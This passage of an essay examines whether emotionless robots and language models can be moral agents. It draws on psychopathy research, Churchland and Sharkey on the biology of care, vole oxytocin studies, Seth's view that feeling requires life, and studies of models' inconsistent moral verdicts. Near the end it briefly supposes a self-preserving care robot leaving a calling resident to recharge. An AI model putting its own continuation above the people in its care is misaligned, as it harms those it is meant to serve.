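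Others think psychopaths know what is wrong but do not care. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser drew this conclusion in 2010 after psychopathic offenders gave much the same answers to dilemmas as healthy people. Marshall and colleagues also suggest it as perhaps the simplest explanation for their small correlations. Semler points out that psychopaths might then be moral agents, though bad ones. This fits how most people react to cruelty. If the nurse shrugs when she hears that the old man broke his hip, his daughter is unlikely to be less angry when she learns that the nurse is indifferent to everyone. If this kind of indifference deserves blame, a person can be blameworthy without being able to feel guilt.

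Another possibility is that psychopaths' main trouble is with reasoning. Semler cites Paul Litton's argument that they have many deficits in rational self-governance, which could make them less responsive to reasons of every kind. Someone who cannot stick to a plan that benefits himself will also fail to keep a promise that benefits someone else. If Litton is right, we can learn nothing from psychopaths about a robot that reasons well but has no feelings. But *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal, Theory of Mind, and inhibitory control to understand moral cognition?* reports that psychopaths seem unimpaired at understanding other minds and restraining their responses, as long as the task involves no emotional material. That makes a purely rational defect less likely.

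The evidence on judgement counts against the idea that psychopaths are wholly ignorant of right and wrong. It does not settle the dispute between Levy and those who think psychopaths merely do not care, because both sides expect a clever psychopath to classify most acts correctly. They disagree about whether he believes his own answers, and about how much that matters for blame.

### Reduced emotion and absent emotion

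All of these people feel some emotion. Levy quotes a rapist who said of his victims' fear that he had been scared himself and had not found it unpleasant. The patients with prefrontal damage lose their tempers. Semler acknowledges that no existing being entirely lacks affective empathy, so there is no direct evidence about whether a being without it could be a moral agent.

The sceptic can accept nearly all the findings and still argue that moral understanding requires some emotion. A person can live a normal life with one kidney, but that does not show that kidneys are unnecessary. Similarly, a little guilt or compassion may be enough for moral understanding, and a being with none might have no such understanding at all. The weak correlation between psychopathy and moral judgement is compatible with this view, because every participant may have had enough feeling for moral understanding.

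It is also hard to draw conclusions about machines from the moral failures of people with impaired emotions. Human children seem to learn morality partly through emotion, so a child who loses emotional capacities early may also fail to learn morality. A robot that never had emotions would not have suffered this loss, and its makers might have built it to learn morality in some other way.

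## The biological basis of caring about others

Praise and punishment teach children morality only because children mind what other people think of them. The philosopher Patricia Churchland has tried to explain why they mind, starting from the way all mammals look after their own bodies. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, uses this explanation to argue that a robot has no concern for itself, and so has nothing that could grow into concern for anyone else.

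### From looking after oneself to looking after others

An animal stays alive by keeping its temperature, energy and other vital quantities within limits, which biologists call homeostasis. Pain, hunger and fear make it act when something threatens that balance. Churchland thinks value begins with this self-preservation. The abstract of her Edinburgh lecture *Morality and the Mammalian Brain* (Gifford Archives, 2010) describes self-preservation values as "values in the most elemental sense".

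Newborn mammals cannot look after themselves, and a mother indifferent to their safety would leave few descendants. Churchland proposes that evolution modified the circuits for self-care so that they also respond to the needs of offspring, extending "me" to "me and mine". When a mother rat's pups are in danger, she is afraid much as she would be for herself. Churchland thinks two hormones, oxytocin and arginine vasopressin, play a large part in this. Both also help to regulate water and minerals in the body. In some species, this care later extended to mates, kin and friends, and sometimes even to strangers.

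According to CARTA's *Braintrust*, a summary of Churchland's 2011 book of that name, attachment makes separation and exclusion painful and the company of loved ones pleasant, and brains adjust to local customs in response to both. A girl whose grandmother goes quiet whenever the girl lies will probably lie less, and may eventually feel uneasy about lying even when nobody could find out. In the autobiographical chapter *Patricia Smith Churchland*, Churchland hypothesizes that attachment is the "neural platform" for moral norms, which she thinks people learn after birth.

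In a passage that Integral World quotes from the book, she bases her main hypothesis on the claim that changes to the oxytocin and vasopressin system can extend care beyond an animal's own young.

### Partners who need each other

Attachment explains why people care about their own children better than it explains why they feel bound by a promise to someone else's child. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello traces the sense of obligation to cooperation instead. He suggests that early humans came to depend on foraging in pairs. Each hunter needed a partner but could look for a better one next time. Both knew what each role in the hunt required, whoever filled it, so the same standards applied to both. If one slacked or took all the meat, he failed the partnership, and his partner could protest on behalf of them both. A hunter who accepted such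 a protest as fair could also make it against himself, and Tomasello thinks guilt began this way. In his account, whole groups came to hold their members to shared norms much later.

Researchers cannot observe those hunters, so the evidence comes mostly from children. In 2011 Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and colleagues found that three-year-olds shared rewards more equally if they had worked together to get them than if they had worked separately side by side or received the rewards without working. Chimpanzees showed no such difference. In a 2009 study by Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues, an experimenter lured three- and four-year-olds away from a game with an adult. Children who had agreed to play together were more likely to acknowledge leaving, for instance by looking at the adult or handing over the toy. Small children therefore seem to have some sense of joint commitment, though these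 studies don't show whether it arose from hunting.

Needing others may explain why humans acquired a sense of obligation, yet not be necessary for having one. A rich recluse who needs no help from anyone can still understand that he broke his word, and he still owes an apology. This is a possible reply to a sceptic about robots, who could say that a machine that needs nobody has no reason to mind being a bad partner.

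### Sharkey's argument

Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, draws on Churchland's idea that human morality develops from caring about oneself and extending that care to others. She infers that a being must be a moral patient before it can develop into a moral agent. Robots cannot begin this development because they do not care about preserving themselves or avoiding pain. If someone removed a wheel from the care robot, it would feel no pain or anxiety, and an injury to the old man would not trouble it either. Its makers could program it to behave as if it cared, but that behaviour would result only from their intervention.

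Sharkey thinks robots lack this concern partly because they do not have bodies in the way animals do. She appeals to autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used for the way a living thing continually produces its own parts. For example, a cell's chemicals make its membrane, and the membrane holds those chemicals in. If this production stops for long, the cell dies. The care robot's parts, by contrast, come from a factory, and an engineer can switch the robot off for a month without changing it.

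Paul, the man born unable to feel pain, would not be hurt by losing a finger, but he would presumably still mind because of what he could no longer do. So the wheel example is better evidence that the robot has nothing to lose than that moral agents must feel pain. Autopoiesis alone doesn't explain caring about others, since moss maintains itself without caring about anything. Sharkey needs the further claim that only a self-maintaining body can have a stake in what happens to it.

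It is also doubtful that care for others has to draw on care for oneself in each individual. Churchland's account is about how the relevant circuits evolved. A woman may be too depressed to care whether she lives and still get up every morning to feed her son because he would otherwise go hungry. Sharkey could reply that the woman still has the circuits for self-care and once cared about herself. That is true, but the requirement would then be about her past or her brain, and Sharkey would have to explain why nothing else could produce the same concern for her son.

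Her conclusion is more cautious than her examples suggest. She admits that it is hard to rule out a future robot that people could train or raise to be moral, but gives the lack of a biological basis as one reason to doubt that they would succeed.

### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Much of the evidence linking oxytocin to attachment comes from prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting bonds with their mates. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, describes classic experiments in which females given oxytocin in the brain came to prefer a familiar male to a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this preference. In males, blocking a vasopressin receptor before mating could prevent a preference for the familiar partner. Prairie voles also console stressed companions by grooming them, and *A narrative review on oxytocin* (2026) reports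 that this behaviour depends on oxytocin too.

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested the link differently, using gene editing to create three separate lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. Each animal lived with a mate for a week and then chose between the mate and a stranger of the opposite sex. Like normal voles, males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their mates than with the strangers. Mutant parents also spent as much time with their pups as normal parents did. Some mutant mothers nursed pups to weaning, which mice without the receptor cannot do, although fewer of the mutant voles' pups survived and those that did weighed less.

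The earlier experimenters had given drugs to adult animals, and Berendzen and colleagues suggest that the drugs may have acted on other receptors as well. Alternatively, voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop some other way to bond. The team found no increase in either hormone but could not rule out subtler compensation.

In *But What Behavior?*, Froemke (2026) denies that the experiment showed the receptor to be dispensable for social bonding. A choice between two tethered voles measures only a small part of a bond. The same group later found that the mutants showed no preference for their mates after six hours together, though they did after five days. Only about half of the mutant mothers' litters survived, compared with nearly all of the normal mothers' litters. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues,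 2026) reports that in early encounters with an unfamiliar mate, mutant females had less contact than normal females, while mutant males had more than normal males. Over time, the mutant females came to respond to their mates much as normal females do. The receptor seems to speed up bonding and affect how it begins, but voles can form at least some kind of bond without it.

The human evidence on oxytocin is weaker. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men inhale a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo and then play an investment game. Forty-five per cent of the oxytocin group entrusted the maximum sum to a stranger, compared with 21 per cent of the placebo group. In 2015 Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough reviewed the attempts to repeat this result and found that the combined effect did not differ reliably from zero. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst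 Fehr from the original team, ran a much larger study, with 677 participants, and again found no overall effect on trust.

These results cast some doubt on Churchland's claim that "cooperation and trust are sensitive to oxytocin levels". Her broader idea that morality grew out of attachment could still be right, because the chemistry of attachment may just be more complicated than she supposed. Sharkey's argument doesn't depend on any particular hormone. But if voles without a working oxytocin receptor can still come to prefer a mate, it is a little harder to believe that caring requires one specific mechanism, even though every mechanism found so far is in a living brain.

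### Monkeys and unequal rewards

Sharkey also believes that other mammals largely share the human sense of justice, and she cites a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, a 2019 review, describes the method. Two capuchin monkeys in neighbouring cages each exchanged a token for food. When both got cucumber, the exchange went smoothly. When one got a grape for the same task, the other often refused to hand over its token or rejected the cucumber. The monkeys seemed offended to Sharkey.

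Several teams repeated the result in capuchins, and others reported similar behaviour in chimpanzees, macaques and dogs. But Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined such studies of 18 species and found no evidence that animals object to receiving less than others. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, a capuchin study from 2025, attributes the conflicting results partly to apparently minor details of the experiments and how the monkeys lived. The question is still open, since *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, also from 2025, reports the effect in one of our closest relatives.

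Even a monkey that reliably refused the cucumber might not be protesting against unfairness. People who reject a low offer in the ultimatum game, the money-sharing game that Koenigs and Tranel gave their patients, also leave the other player with nothing. But an animal's refusal usually takes nothing from its partner and so makes the inequality worse, as *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out. The animal may also refuse because it is disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it something better. *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having either a human or a machine hand out the food. The macaques refused more often when it came from the human.

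If disappointment is the right explanation, the monkeys have no sense of justice, but they may have something like the beginnings of resentment, because they react differently to someone who could have treated them better. Sharkey's argument requires only that mammals care about themselves and extend this care to others, and the capuchin experiment has little bearing on that.

### From origins to requirements

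Churchland's account of how mammals came to care about one another could be right in every detail without showing that a robot would need the same biology to care. The origin of a human ability need not be a condition of having it. For example, people probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, but a pocket calculator can add without fingers.

In *Moral Mechanisms*, Davenport (2014) agrees with Churchland that human morals have their roots in evolution and in the long dependence of human infants, but thinks biology plays only an incidental part in what morality is. He sees morals as rules for how members of a group treat one another so that they and the group do well. To behave morally, an agent has to recognise others, predict how its actions will affect them, and take those effects into account when it chooses. Davenport finds nothing biological in these requirements and thinks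 that biology, if anything, gets in the way, since humans forget things, get bored and lose track of long arguments.

Davenport relies on computationalism, roughly the thesis that thinking is a form of computation. If it is true, any medium that can carry out the right computations can support the same mind, just as the same program can run on different machines. He accepts that if only biological beings could be moral agents, computationalism would be false.

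Davenport's idea of moral agency is much less demanding than Sharkey's. He sees no principled line between agents and patients, and he is willing to credit a search-and-rescue dog with good intentions. Sharkey could agree that a robot might behave morally in this sense and still deny that anyone could properly blame it. Davenport also says that moral action presupposes agents with needs, and he explains ethics as a way of managing self-interest among individuals who depend on one another. That brings him closer to Sharkey than he appears to notice. He thinks robots will need electricity and metals as humans need oxygen and water. Sharkey would presumably say that a robot needs electricity only as a lamp does, and that it doesn't matter to the lamp whether it gets any. This leaves open whether engineers could build a robot to which it did matter.

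Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, thinks biology is "a bit of a red herring" in Sharkey's argument and that emotion does the real work. He reconstructs it as follows:

1. Moral agency requires emotions such as empathy, shame, regret and resentment.
2. Only a being made of living material can have these emotions.
3. Robots cannot be made of living material.
4. So robots cannot be moral agents.

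Danaher asks what necessary connection there could be between emotion and biology. The claim that one exists reminds him of the time when biologists thought a life force (élan vital) separated living things from inanimate ones. Modern biology has dropped that idea and treats organisms as very complicated biochemical machines, and Danaher sees no unbridgeable gap between them and other machines.

His reconstruction leaves out the idea that care for others grows from care for oneself, which gives biology a somewhat larger role in Sharkey's argument. A defender of the second premise doesn't have to believe in a life force. Digestion is ordinary chemistry, but a computer model of a stomach doesn't digest anything. If feeling is like digestion in this way, it could depend on what living bodies do without being mysterious.

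### Whether feeling requires life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a view of this kind in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2025. He argues that the brain's most basic task is to regulate the body. It continually predicts the state of the heart, the gut and the blood, and acts to keep them within limits. In his theory, emotions and moods are how we experience this regulation. Seth therefore suspects that feeling depends on being alive, and that intelligence alone would not produce it.

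Seth also rejects the comparison between a brain and a computer running a program. Someone can copy a program to another laptop without losing anything, but Seth argues that a brain has no clean division between program and machine, because a neuron's activity both depends on its chemistry and changes it. He adds that a simulated brain might feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. He thinks artificial consciousness is much less likely than many people assume, though he does not claim to have proved it impossible.

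Functionalists, who think that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of, have an older argument against this. David Chalmers imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If feeling depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish at some point while the person still insisted that everything felt normal, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. Seth answers that no chip could do everything a neuron does, because neurons also keep themselves alive. This makes the operation look impossible in practice, but it may not answer Chalmers, who needs the chips to match only the parts of a neuron's activity that are relevant to feeling.

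Davenport suggests that the "feel" of a state may be a side effect of the system's architecture, in which case a machine with the right architecture would have it too. He offers this as a guess, with no test to confirm it. Seth's position has a similar weakness. Every being known to feel anything is alive, but every such being also evolved on Earth, and nobody infers that feeling requires having evolved on Earth.

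Seth would also have to say which feature of life is essential. Self-maintenance is the obvious candidate, but it cannot be sufficient, since bacteria maintain themselves and few people think they feel. If it is necessary, Seth would also have to say whether it must involve the chemistry of living cells. A machine that gathered materials and rebuilt its own parts would maintain itself in some sense. To exclude such a machine, a defender of Seth would have to explain what the chemistry adds, which is close to what Danaher asked Sharkey.

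If Seth is right, ordinary silicon robots will never feel guilt, however sophisticated their software becomes. Rodogno's premise that current robots cannot feel moral emotions would then apply to all future robots of this kind too. But Seth's theory would not support the premise that moral agents must be able to feel such emotions, because a theory of what produces feeling does not show that moral agency requires it.

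Seth's view would not exclude every artificial being either. Danaher's third premise, that robots cannot be made of living material, is already doubtful. In 2020, researchers at Tufts University and the University of Vermont built "xenobots", tiny machines made of living frog cells that moved around a dish and healed after the researchers cut them. Xenobots are both artificial and alive, though nobody supposes that they are moral agents.

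## How language models use moral concepts

Language models learned the word "wrong" from text, without a childhood or a body. Nobody has shown that they can feel guilt or resentment. Rodogno argues that only a being capable of such emotions can know when they are warranted. If he is right and language models lack that capacity, we should expect them to misuse moral words in ways that most people do not.

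Studies of people with weakened moral emotions suggest mistakes to look for in language models. A model might treat talking in class and hitting a classmate as the same sort of offence, as some psychopaths seemed to do in Blair's study. Like the patients with prefrontal damage, it might be unusually ready to approve of killing one person to save several. Or it might repeat familiar verdicts accurately but make mistakes about new cases, as Rodogno's blind woman might about colours that nobody had described to her.

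### Earlier machines

In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol built a robot that could stop other small robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. Before each move, the rescuer simulated how each available action would affect itself and the others, then chose the one with the best predicted result. Winfield called it an "ethical zombie". It did well when it had one robot to save. When two headed for the hole at once, it sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 trials it switched between them for so long that both fell in.

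The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson had earlier worked on a program called MedEthEx, which advised on medical cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains how it learned. For each training case, a medical ethicist scored the possible responses on four duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She also marked the response she thought right. The program then searched for a rule that would derive all her verdicts from her scores. It needed one definite verdict for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

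Neither machine is a good test of Rodogno's argument. Winfield's team decided which outcomes counted as bad. In MedEthEx, the ethicist had to recognize that a refusal put the patient's autonomy at stake, and judge how seriously, before the program had any input.

### Comparisons with human advice

A language model can respond to almost any situation that someone describes to it. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to explain why each of ten misdeeds was or was not wrong. Five were moral violations, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were violations of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired each explanation with the best one from a class of 68 undergraduates and showed the pairs to 286 American adults, without mentioning that a computer had written one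 explanation in each pair.

The adults agreed more with GPT-4's explanations and rated their author as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational. Ratings of compassion did not reliably differ. Once told that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, 80 per cent of the adults identified it more than half the time. Many said the computer's explanations were more rational and less emotional. In the robbery case, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the passer-by's right to safety and autonomy.

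*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with a more demanding standard, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. The raters found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance.

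A system with no grasp of wrongness would be unlikely to do this well. But both studies measured readers' impressions of the answers, and a fluent writer with poor judgement can impress people. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style. *A moral Turing test*, which used older models, also found that people agreed more with justifications they thought a human had written, regardless of who wrote them.

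A team led by Matthew Grizzard avoided the problem of style by comparing numerical ratings. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-4o, predicted how people would judge 60 situations. Their predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. If a lack of feeling made the models miss how serious wrongdoing is, we would expect them to rate bad acts too leniently, much as the patients who could not feel pain underrated the pain of accidents.

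### Looking for the predicted mistakes

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports a test of whether two OpenAI models are unusually ready to sacrifice someone. The researchers asked each model for advice on the footbridge dilemma 1,000 times. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man and advised against it 89 per cent of the time. The reasoning model o1-mini recommended pushing him 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4o therefore showed no sign of the prefrontal patients' readiness to sacrifice, while o1-mini may have shown some. It is hard to attribute the difference to feeling, since GPT-4o would have to have felt more horror at the push than o1-mini did. The dilemma is also so famous that either model could have taken its answer from what people have written about it.

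The evidence on moral and conventional rules is less direct. Aharoni and colleagues included violations of both, but they measured how readers rated GPT-4's explanations. They did not ask GPT-4 whether a robbery would still be wrong if the law allowed it, which is the key question in Blair's task.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examines the internal activity of openly available models instead. The researchers trained six linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a direction in a model's internal activity corresponding to a concept. Each probe covered a different kind of moral concern, including harm, cheating, betrayal and disrespect for authority. The six directions overlapped but did not merge into a single signal for "bad". When a dilemma set two concerns against each other, the model's activity was partly a combination of the directions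 for both, and most of the rest was specific to the conflict.

These models therefore distinguish between kinds of wrongdoing. This still falls short of distinguishing morality from convention, since the six categories treat disrespect for authority as a moral concern like any other. The researchers also found that the structure reflected statistics of the training text, as one would expect if the models had learned their moral categories from human writing.

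### Answers that change with the wording

The clearest mistakes that researchers have found are contradictory answers to the same dilemma when the question is worded differently. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Language models tend to answer no when asked whether you leave the call to help, and also when asked whether you stay on the call rather than help.

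Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder documented this pattern in a 2025 paper, which first appeared as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). They began by giving 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas they had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good. Later studies also found a tendency in the models to say "no". In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, rewording the question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

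Someone who gives opposite advice depending on whether a friend asks "Should I go?" or "Should I stay?" is not responding to the reasons for going or staying. These results therefore count against the moral competence of the models that Cheung and her colleagues tested. They are much weaker evidence for Rodogno's view, because a lack of guilt or resentment explains them poorly.

The fourth study suggests a better explanation, which is that the biases come from fine-tuning a model to give answers people like. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the team compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version, which its developers had fine-tuned in this way, showed both biases. Neither bias appeared in a version trained only to predict text or in one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Presumably the text predictor did not feel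 more guilt than the chatbot, so guilt does not explain the difference. Omission bias is also common in people with ordinary emotions, so it is not good evidence that a model lacks them.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgements could no longer be accepted.

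In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, mostly older or small ones, on 218 pairs of scenarios designed to separate a dislike of acting from a view about the outcome. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is ready to kill it to end its suffering. In one version the friend waits for the driver's word, and in the other he will go ahead unless the driver stops him. A model that answers "no" both to telling him to do it and to stopping him has avoided acting without settling what should happen to the deer. The models did this in 6 to 55 per cent of the pairs, and the larger model in each of three families did it less often than the smaller one. When the models stated a moral principle before answering, the average rate fell, but some answers changed to intervening in both versions.

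*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on newer systems, from 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang had the models rate both courses of action in each of 20 dilemmas, varying the scale and wording. On a measure from −1 to 1, the results typically differed by only about 0.14 between equivalent forms of the question.

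Yes-or-no questions gave much less stable results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the largest bias, 0.91 out of a possible 1, when it answered without reasoning first. It tended to choose the word "no" and whichever option came last. Reasoning before answering removed most of this bias, but did not have the same effect on every model. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the usual test, yet it favoured affirmative verdicts even when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no".

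Huang also collected free-text answers about what the models would do, and used other models to classify them. About 97 per cent of the answers committed to one course of action, and they agreed closely with the numerical ratings. So the models seem to judge the dilemmas fairly consistently, though yes-or-no questions can distort their judgements. That makes it harder to dismiss those judgements as accidents of wording. But Huang does not infer that the models are morally competent, since a model may have copied an answer that it gives consistently.

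### From performance to competence

In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, argued that existing tests of language models' moral judgement show whether a model gives good answers (moral performance) but not whether it bases them on morally relevant considerations (moral competence). Similarly, a student who has memorised last year's exam answers may get full marks without understanding the subject. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes the paper with the help of co-author Joshua May.

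The first difficulty Haas and colleagues describe is the facsimile problem, which is that a model can imitate moral reasoning without being able to reason morally. Training data already includes the standard dilemmas and much of the commentary on them. They propose writing new cases whose expected answers are hard to guess. One of their examples involves the complicated family relationships that artificial insemination can create. A model that relied on superficial resemblance might condemn such a case as incest.

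They also want researchers to change one detail of a case at a time and check whether the model changes its verdict only when it should. This is close to a test of reasons-responsiveness. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its verdict when researchers add the party. It should keep the same verdict if they move the lie from Monday to Tuesday, or change only the wording or the format. In the case of the night nurse who promised to call if the old man fell, the model should blame her less if she spent the night keeping another resident alive, but not if she was wearing a green cardigan.

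The last difficulty Haas and colleagues describe is that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. They don't think a clever question can solve this, and they suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related worry that the models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of their own.

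Most research has not tested competence in this sense. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that most tests use scenarios that already highlight the morally important facts. Like MedEthEx's training cases, these scenarios are too easy because someone else has already identified those facts.

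Models have done worse when they had to pick out the morally relevant facts themselves. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites a 2025 study in which models that interpret video were far worse than people at understanding social norms in scenes filmed from a participant's viewpoint. It also cites a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. A care robot would face both problems, since nobody would write out the relevant facts for it before it acted.

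*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, 2026) offers further evidence of imitation. Kasat used Kohlberg's stages of moral development to classify more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. Regardless of model size, nearly all the responses appealed to the kind of general principle found in the two highest stages, although most people reason at the fourth. Some models repeatedly gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. Models might well produce this pattern if they had learned mainly how admirable moral reasoning sounds.

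The most optimistic evidence comes from a reanalysis of *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores models' discussions of dilemmas against lists of points that human experts thought a good answer should cover. Three leading models scored between 68 and 72 per cent on a sample of 100 cases. The reanalysis, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argues that these scores understate their ability, because the models wrote open-ended answers while the experts wrote lists. When the models wrote lists too, they covered well over 80 per cent of the experts' points. Some 44 per cent of the experts' lists also broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by about 18 points.

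However, the list-writing test hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81 per cent of the experts' points in its lists but scored only 54 per cent for its open-ended answers. Models seem to learn easily from text how to list considerations that might matter. Weighing those considerations and reaching a sensible conclusion is closer to what a moral agent has to do, and the list-writing results provide less evidence of that ability.

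### Using the concept and caring about it

May does not think that current AI systems are morally competent, but he allows that future ones might be. If a future system passed every test that he and his colleagues propose, it could use the concept of wrongness appropriately and accurately, so it would have that concept on the account of concepts that Rodogno and Semler roughly share. If it also felt nothing, Rodogno would be wrong that this ability requires moral emotions.

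A sceptic could reply that the model might have feelings, in which case it would not be a counterexample. She could also object that its moral knowledge is second-hand, but a student who learns geometry from a textbook still knows geometry, even if she could never have discovered it. The model's dependence on human writers would support only the weaker claim that moral concepts would not exist if nobody had ever felt guilt or resentment.

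The sceptic's better reply is that these studies mostly test judgements about actions, whereas Rodogno's argument is about when emotions are warranted. A more direct test would use cases like the exhausted nurse who blames herself and the lazy one who does not. A model would have to say which nurse ought to feel guilty, and change its answer when the relevant facts changed. The cases would also have to be unlike any in the model's training text, since people have written a great deal about misplaced guilt.

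Even if a model passed all the tests in *Nature*, we would learn less about whether it cared. The tests measure whether relevant facts determine a model's answers, but a fact can determine an answer without mattering to whoever gives it, as the case of Levy's anthropologist shows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that some people reserve "moral competence" for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack it in that sense.

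A model that gives the correct moral verdict may still not act on it. A model running a care home's telephones at night might say that breaking a promise is wrong, then fail to make a promised call to a resident's daughter because its instructions were to keep costs down. Making the call would be better evidence than the verdict that the promise influenced its choice. Véliz would still say that the promise meant nothing to the model unless it could feel.

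## Machines with needs and emotion-like states

Rodogno excludes robots from moral agency only as long as they lack moral emotions and interests that people can recognise. Some researchers want to supply these by building machines that must maintain themselves, as animals do. Others have found internal states in language models that work in some ways like emotions, although nobody deliberately put them there.

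### Bodies that can fail

Engineers often think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. The neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals these are. A care robot may return to its charger when its battery runs low, but only because someone programmed it to. Man and Damasio propose giving machines their own goal of self-preservation, pursued through a process like homeostasis. In animals, they argue, feelings are the mental expression of the body's condition and help regulate behaviour. A machine that had to maintain its own body might therefore develop "equivalents to feeling" and come to care about what it does. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes the idea as building a robot that can sense danger to its existence.

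The proposal relies on soft robotics, which makes machines out of flexible materials, including electronic skins that can locate damage. It also requires more than self-regulation, since a thermostat regulates a room's temperature and nobody thinks it cares about the cold. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, explain what a vulnerable body adds: "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart." A starving animal, for example, grows weaker and so finds it harder to get food, whereas a thermostat works as well in a cold house as in a warm one.

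A need of this kind also differs from a description of a need. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, points out that a language model can ignore a message about a low battery, or a later message can contradict it. A robot with an empty battery stops. Zare adds that a machine with a stake in its own survival could be dangerous. For example, a care robot might leave to recharge while a resident is calling for help.

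Such a robot would answer part of Sharkey's objection, because losing a wheel would threaten something it was trying to protect. It is less clear whether the robot would mind the loss. Anyone who thinks, like Seth, that feeling requires life will expect the robot to protect itself without feeling anything.

### Seven abilities for a moral robot

A robot could look after itself without caring about anyone else. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, list what else it would need in order to tell right from wrong for itself:

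1. values of its own that come from its body;
2. moral principles that develop through its dealings with the world and with other agents;
3. social emotions, such as shame and pride, that work much as fear and hope do;
4. the ability to learn these emotions by watching others;
5. an understanding of causes and of who is responsible for what;
6. the ability to learn and predict the consequences of actions;
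7. an understanding of other agents' goals, so that it can tell helping from hindering.

Their example is a robot that sees one agent hit another, who cries out. The robot should recognise that the second agent is hurt and that the first is responsible. It should then feel an appropriate emotion, such as anger or compassion, and reproach or block the attacker. They argue that the seven abilities are a basis for robots that can feel guilt, shame and pride.

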